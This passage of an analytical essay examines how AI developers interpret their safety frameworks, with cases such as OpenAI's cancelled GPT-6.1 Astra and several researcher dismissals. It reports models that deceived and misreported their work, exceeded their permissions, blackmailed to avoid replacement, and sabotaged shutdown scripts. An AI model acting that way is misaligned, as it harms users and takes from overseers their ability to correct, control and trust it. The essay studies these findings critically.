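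The Midas Project asked whether Google had published a new risk evaluation. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the first answer some basis, since it describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model.

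A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the public used a frontier model for seven days before anyone outside Google could read its evaluation. This inference is based on timing, but it is reasonable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", which probably began before the earlier launch.

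Google's first answer was weak even if it was accurate. The promise depends on performance, so a large enough improvement should prompt new tests whatever the underlying model. The second answer is better because, in Gallagher's quotation, Google commits to evaluating but not to publishing by a given day. If Google ran the tests before 12 February, it may have kept its promise but explained itself badly.

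The new card did more to settle whether the model was safe than whether Google had followed the right procedure. Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels, and that Deep Think mode made the model no better at hacking. But the old results would have been a poor substitute for new tests. The average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 matches a human reference solution, and the model solved three situational-awareness tests almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently.

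Reusing old test results can be legitimate. Google did it openly for Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that the model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already tested. That reasoning doesn't apply to a product that Google was advertising as much more capable.

### GPT-6 Astra: a pause and a phased release

After the Hugging Face attack, several safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that OpenAI would not tell Fortune whether it agreed. Johnston conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute. One route to Critical requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and nobody outside OpenAI knew how severe the flaws used in the attack had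 been.

In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. On 3 September the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the model had reached the Critical level and had much stronger protections. Selected organisations got it first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other paying customers would follow within days, while the strongest hacking features would stay with a small group of trusted testers.

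The standard held here, at least in part. OpenAI accepted a delay of some weeks and kept the most dangerous features off general sale. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did exactly what it had promised, because it had promised to halt "further development" and paused only portions of the work. In August, though, it had said only that it could not rule out Critical. OpenAI has left outsiders unable to tell when it decided that the model had reached that level, or what work continued afterward.

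Anthropic had set a precedent by restricting the release of Mythos. Once one leading company has restricted a model that is good at hacking, another can more easily explain to its customers why they must wait. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's rollout with Anthropic's decision and describes OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat is sensible, but customers who decided to adopt the model before the revision didn't have it.

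### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release

The strongest case of a standard holding came on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October, and it gave no new date, according to a Reuters story in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

In internal tests, the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it fell short on staying within the task and permissions a user had given it, and on telling users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model was more deceptive than the earlier one and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Persistence and overstepping may be related, since a model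 that keeps trying may be more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

The explanation comes mainly from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and the press accounts give no scores or pass mark. The Preparedness Framework also sets no limit on how often a model may overstep or misreport its work. Outsiders therefore can't check this failure any better than they could have checked a pass, though a company has much less reason to invent a failure.

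OpenAI released nothing in the model's place. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin, so the company gave up a headline product when it would have been most useful.

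The loss from waiting, D in the earlier release rule, was probably modest and smaller than it looked. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, had come out the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission*.

Releasing the model would also have been unusually risky. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Customers would have noticed the flaws too, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model it has already scheduled, but weaker evidence that it would do so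 over a flaw customers would never see.

### What the cases can show about competition

The timing of a rival's launch can't show that competition motivated a disputed release. Leading developers release something every few weeks, so almost any decision will fall close to a competitor's launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nolan described as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in coding. But Anthropic also launched a model on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

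The Codex requirement also applied to OpenAI's internal use of the model, so postponing the public release would not have satisfied it while staff kept using the model at scale. If OpenAI used weaker safeguards to save time, it may have been trying to speed up its own research as much as to reach customers sooner. Careless drafting could also explain much of this.

In all three disputes, the company resolved the doubt in favour of release. This may reflect bias, but it may also reflect which cases get noticed, since a watchdog looks for lenient readings and nobody files a complaint when a company reads its rules too strictly. OpenAI took the stricter course when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm evidence, and this drew far less criticism than the disputed clause.

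The number of known breaches is a poor guide to how often standards fail, because nobody has a full list of the releases to which a safety commitment applied, let alone of those that a company briefly and quietly postponed to finish its tests. Three disputed releases would be 20% of 15 releases but 2% of 150. The known cases in which a standard held are also a selected sample, because companies like to publicise their restraint.

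Breaches are also easier to spot when the rules are clear. xAI has dropped its numerical limit, so a count of its breaches could fall without its models becoming any safer.

The cases fit the pattern of the English hospitals, where competition improved what buyers could see and worsened what they couldn't. OpenAI held back a model whose faults would have annoyed users, but released one with a missing safeguard that users couldn't see. Two decisions by one company are far too few to establish the pattern. Better evidence would be a dated record of every release decision, including delays, that showed how the rule was interpreted before the results came in. A regulator could ask for this record without setting any technical standards.

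### Warning signs

Some features of these cases are easy to look for in the next system card.

| Warning sign | Example | What would ease the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reinterprets a term after seeing the result | OpenAI's "in conjunction with" | A document from before the tests that uses the same reading |
| The developer changes a test or its scoring close to launch | xAI's regraded MASK for Grok 4.5 | The score under the old method as well |
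| A score lands just under the limit | Grok 4.1, at 49% | A margin of error, or a repeat by outsiders |
| The developer reuses an older model's results | Google's first answer about Deep Think | A reason to think the new model is no more capable, as with Gemini 3 Flash |
| The safety report, or an important caveat, comes out after release | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra | The dates of the tests, and who saw the results before launch |

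Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Developers sometimes find mistakes in their tests, and correcting a report is better than leaving it wrong. xAI revised its MASK result for Grok 4.6 five days after publishing the card, according to the change log in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A reader who spots one of the signs should ask for the item in the last column, and should worry more if the developer could easily supply it and doesn't.

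The first and third signs can appear only where a developer has written a rule precise enough to break, so their absence is not reassuring when the framework is vague.

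## What reputation and careers do to judgment

When a rule leaves room for interpretation, a reader has to rely partly on the people who interpret it. Their reputations, their careers and the value of their shares may depend on which interpretation they choose.

### How reputation can enforce a standard

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that when colleagues later proposed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, somebody often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change publicly in its next update. Staff could still make the change.

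Karnofsky is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her. But the example is specific, and he says he is unsure whether the work on filters was worth the effort, a doubt that someone promoting the company would probably have left out.

This kind of pressure affects only decisions that somebody notices. Nobody had to justify leaving contractors' chats unfiltered, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the omission.

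Outside criticism can also change a company's plans. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal AI bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026. Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the bill would have barred states from requiring safety plans or independent evaluations, and made it very hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous model. After fierce criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin thinks the promised changes miss the main problem, because states still couldn't stop a model's training or release.

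Wiblin believes such criticism works partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys" and leave. Anthropic is especially exposed to this because it has recruited many people who care about safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now losing allies in the movement that helped create it.

### When candour looks worse than silence

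A developer that finds and reports a problem can look worse than one that never checked for it. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that in a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Many headlines treated this as a fault of Claude, which brought Anthropic bad publicity. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) described a similar test of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta both did so in 80%.

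Customers do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. Any commercial penalty for candour was too small to see, though the growth doesn't show that candour helped, because customers were probably buying the models for their coding ability. Gizmodo reported record revenue again in 2026, after Anthropic took a public stand against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That is weaker evidence, because refusing to allow a use is different from admitting a fault.

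In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that its own safeguards might be inadequate. This didn't put investors off either, and the company raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, so these warnings show legal caution as much as candour.

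OpenAI fared worse after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and let METR investigate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes METR's findings as laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. People were reacting largely to the attack, which OpenAI could hardly have hidden from its victim. Even so, a rival that had a near miss that summer and told nobody would have avoided that reaction.

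Fear of looking bad may also affect how a company describes an incident. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked this back.

One remedy would be for every developer to run the same tests and publish the results on the same day, so that no developer stands out just for having tested.

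### What company researchers have at stake

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average is misleading because early employees have far more than recent ones. Estimates in Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* put nearly 600 employees above $100 million and about 2,800 above $10 million, so the median employee probably has a little over $10 million.

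Employees receive these shares gradually, and anyone who resigns gives up any unvested shares, which can be worth a great deal. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 had become worth about $66 million on average.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports, so their conclusions about a model can move the share price much more than most employees' can. Both are co-founders, and each co-founder holds more than $20 billion in shares. If a delayed release took 5% off the price, each would lose at least $1 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). Each would still lose at least $200 million on the fifth they keep.

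The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to counter this pressure, but shareholders can dissolve it by majority vote if all seven founders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore join forces to neutralise the trust in a fight over delaying a model.

Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a reason to hope the share price stays high, even if they want nothing for themselves. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that its earlier employees pledge, up to a limit. The charity therefore gets four shares for each one pledged, and loses $4 if the price falls by $1.

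Money may influence people's judgment less than the wish for colleagues' respect, an interesting job or access to models that nobody outside the company has seen. They may also clear what they write with the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says he showed his essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publication, though he was speaking only for himself. Few writers disclose this, and readers can't tell what, if anything, such a check changed.

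A stake in the company is more likely to affect small judgments, such as whether an ambiguous test result counts as a pass, than to stop employees from holding alarming views about AI. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they are building. Hubinger, who managed him, has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

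### What outside researchers have at stake

Outside researchers need grants and access to models, and many will later want a job at an AI company. The field is small enough that people often move between the companies and outside organisations, so a reviewer who criticises a company may be criticising old friends or a future employer. Benton left Anthropic for METR, and Carlsmith joined Anthropic from a large funder of AI safety work. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had earlier worked at Anthropic, at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Apollo Research, which evaluates models.

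Raising alarm also brings rewards. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post warning of human extinction drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Groups that warn of catastrophe raise money from people who fear one. And if most of a researcher's friends already expect disaster, they may question a reassuring result more closely than a frightening one.

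### What sponsorship does to findings

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that the share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI professors at four prominent universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. These figures show how common possible conflicts of interest are, but not whether they change researchers' conclusions.

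The best evidence on how sponsorship affects research comes from medicine. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and drew favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If half of the other studies drew favourable conclusions, about 67% of the sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results.

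Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. So a reader who relied on those checks would have missed the difference. Companies may get good results by choosing a weak rival treatment or by publishing selectively. They may also sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, so some of the gap may not be bias.

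The comparison with AI is limited because a drug trial has a control group and usually a main outcome that the researchers chose in advance, while many AI safety tests have neither. A developer that tests its own model also has more control over the test than a sponsor that pays a hospital to run a trial, so the bias could be larger. It could also be in the opposite direction, because a company can profit from making its model sound dangerously powerful. Nobody appears to have done a comparable review for AI safety, so it would be a mistake to apply the 1.34 to system cards.

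### How safety researchers come to accept a result

Most AI safety findings first appear as preprints (papers that no journal or conference has reviewed) or as posts on a company's website. Formal peer review takes months, and reviewers rarely rerun experiments. They also often disagree. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

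Criticism on forums such as LessWrong is much faster, and the researchers often reply within days. But nobody is obliged to read a given post, and readers' votes partly reflect what they already believe. The best check is to have someone else rerun the experiment, which is easiest when the researchers have released their code. Even then, rerunning it may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

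A dispute in 2025 shows the process working well. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. The model did this in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused, because it had also been told to finish a set of maths problems. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

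Palisade then tested more models and wordings, and made a narrower, better supported claim than its first. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025) reported that some models still interfered with the script despite explicit instructions, but that how often they did so depended heavily on the wording.

Both sides had a stake in the result. Palisade gets more attention when its findings are frightening, and its critics worked for a company that sells AI models. These interests hardly mattered in this case, because anybody with access to the model could change the wording and see what happened.

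### What departing staff report

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, he said he had resigned because the company's culture was broken. He thought OpenAI relied on fixing problems as they came up, which was too risky for such capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

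According to Mint, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The last point was true, since it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, but a company can cancel one model and still rush the others.

Robinson's account is directly relevant to safety claims because he oversaw the documents in which OpenAI makes them. But press accounts of the essay don't mention any report that he considers false. The essay gives readers good reason to ask how much time staff had to prepare a system card, but not to assume that its contents are wrong.

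Coxon resigned after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. So his warning was about where the race was heading rather than a specific breach.

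Some departures from AI companies have little to do with fears of catastrophe. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. One of them, Zoë Hitzig, resigned from OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

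The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they say they worked within the norms of the time. Wang's managers told her they were firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports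 that Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says it found a serious breach of trust that the letter does not mention. The company has not said publicly what the breach was.

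Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the public facts fit both a company dismissing people who handled valuable secrets carelessly and one using a security rule to get rid of critics. Either way, employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably say less. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented, although people may not want to discuss a colleague's dismissal in public.

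The trio feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators, but in November it signed agreements with four such groups. They also asked for clear rules on what staff may tell these groups. Anthropic has partly done this by telling employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

### What the law protects

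California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The protection is narrow. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee can report to, so it probably would not protect messages to METR. A pretraining researcher like Coxon may not count as a covered employee. Unless the company has broken the law, the danger an employee reports must be "specific and substantial", which would be hard to show for a complaint like Robinson's that the whole company moves too fast.

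Contracts can keep people quiet too. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. A former employee's silence may therefore not mean approval.

### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, has written a letter asking employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argues that safety work inside them isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the goal of getting the next model out. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, especially better information and resources. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He has a stake in his advice, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer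 AI, and he says in the letter that it needs people like his readers.

The usual argument for staying at an AI developer is that somebody less careful would take the job. Insiders can also do things that outsiders can't. Korbak helped METR investigate his own employer, and Wang and 393 other OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development. But OpenAI removed three of its most outspoken safety researchers in one afternoon.

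Some people plan to stay quietly at AI companies and blow the whistle at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons to doubt that this would work: companies will probably show the most important information only to senior staff, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and the evidence may not be clear enough to convince anyone.

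Departures also change the mix of opinion among a company's remaining staff. Suppose 40 of 100 employees think a model is dangerous, and half of those 40 leave. The share who think so falls from 40% to 25%, or 20 of the remaining 80. A staff survey like the one in Anthropic's February report would then look more reassuring, even though the model hadn't changed.

### How much a resignation proves

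A large company will always have some employees who leave in protest. If one in 500 of Anthropic's staff did so each year, that would be about ten people, so readers can infer little from the number of such resignations alone.

Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. But sincere people can be wrong, and Coxon's forecast deserves about as much weight as one from an equally expert colleague who stayed.

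First-hand observations deserve more weight. Robinson saw how OpenAI prepared for 12 launches, which few people outside the company could know about. If several people from one team separately described the same shortcut, that would be stronger evidence, and enough to justify asking the company for its records.

### Weighing a speaker who has a stake

A person's stake in a claim changes how much their statement about it should affect a reader's opinion, and sometimes makes the statement more convincing. Suppose a reader starts undecided, at 50%, and hears from one of two reviewers. The figures are made up, but the pattern is general.

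| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who gains from a "safe" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of calling a safe model safe | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of calling a dangerous model safe | 30% | 60% |
| Reader's confidence that the model is safe, after a "safe" verdict | 75% | 62% |
| Reader's confidence that it is dangerous, after a "dangerous" verdict | 88% | 95% |

A favorable verdict from a reviewer who gains by giving one is still some evidence, but an unfavorable verdict from that reviewer is stronger evidence than one from an independent reviewer. If a campaigner gains from alarm, their reassuring verdicts should count for more.

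Some questions help to apply this to a real speaker:

- Which answer would benefit this person? Shares usually reward reassurance, but donations and public attention can reward alarm.
- Did they see it themselves? Robinson saw launches being prepared, while Coxon was mostly predicting.
- Could they have said the opposite without losing their job, their access or their unvested shares?
- Have they ever said something that hurt their own side? Karnofsky did when he described the pressure to find Anthropic's models harmless.
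- Can somebody with no stake check it? Anyone with access to o3 could rerun the shutdown test, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the breach of trust it says it found.
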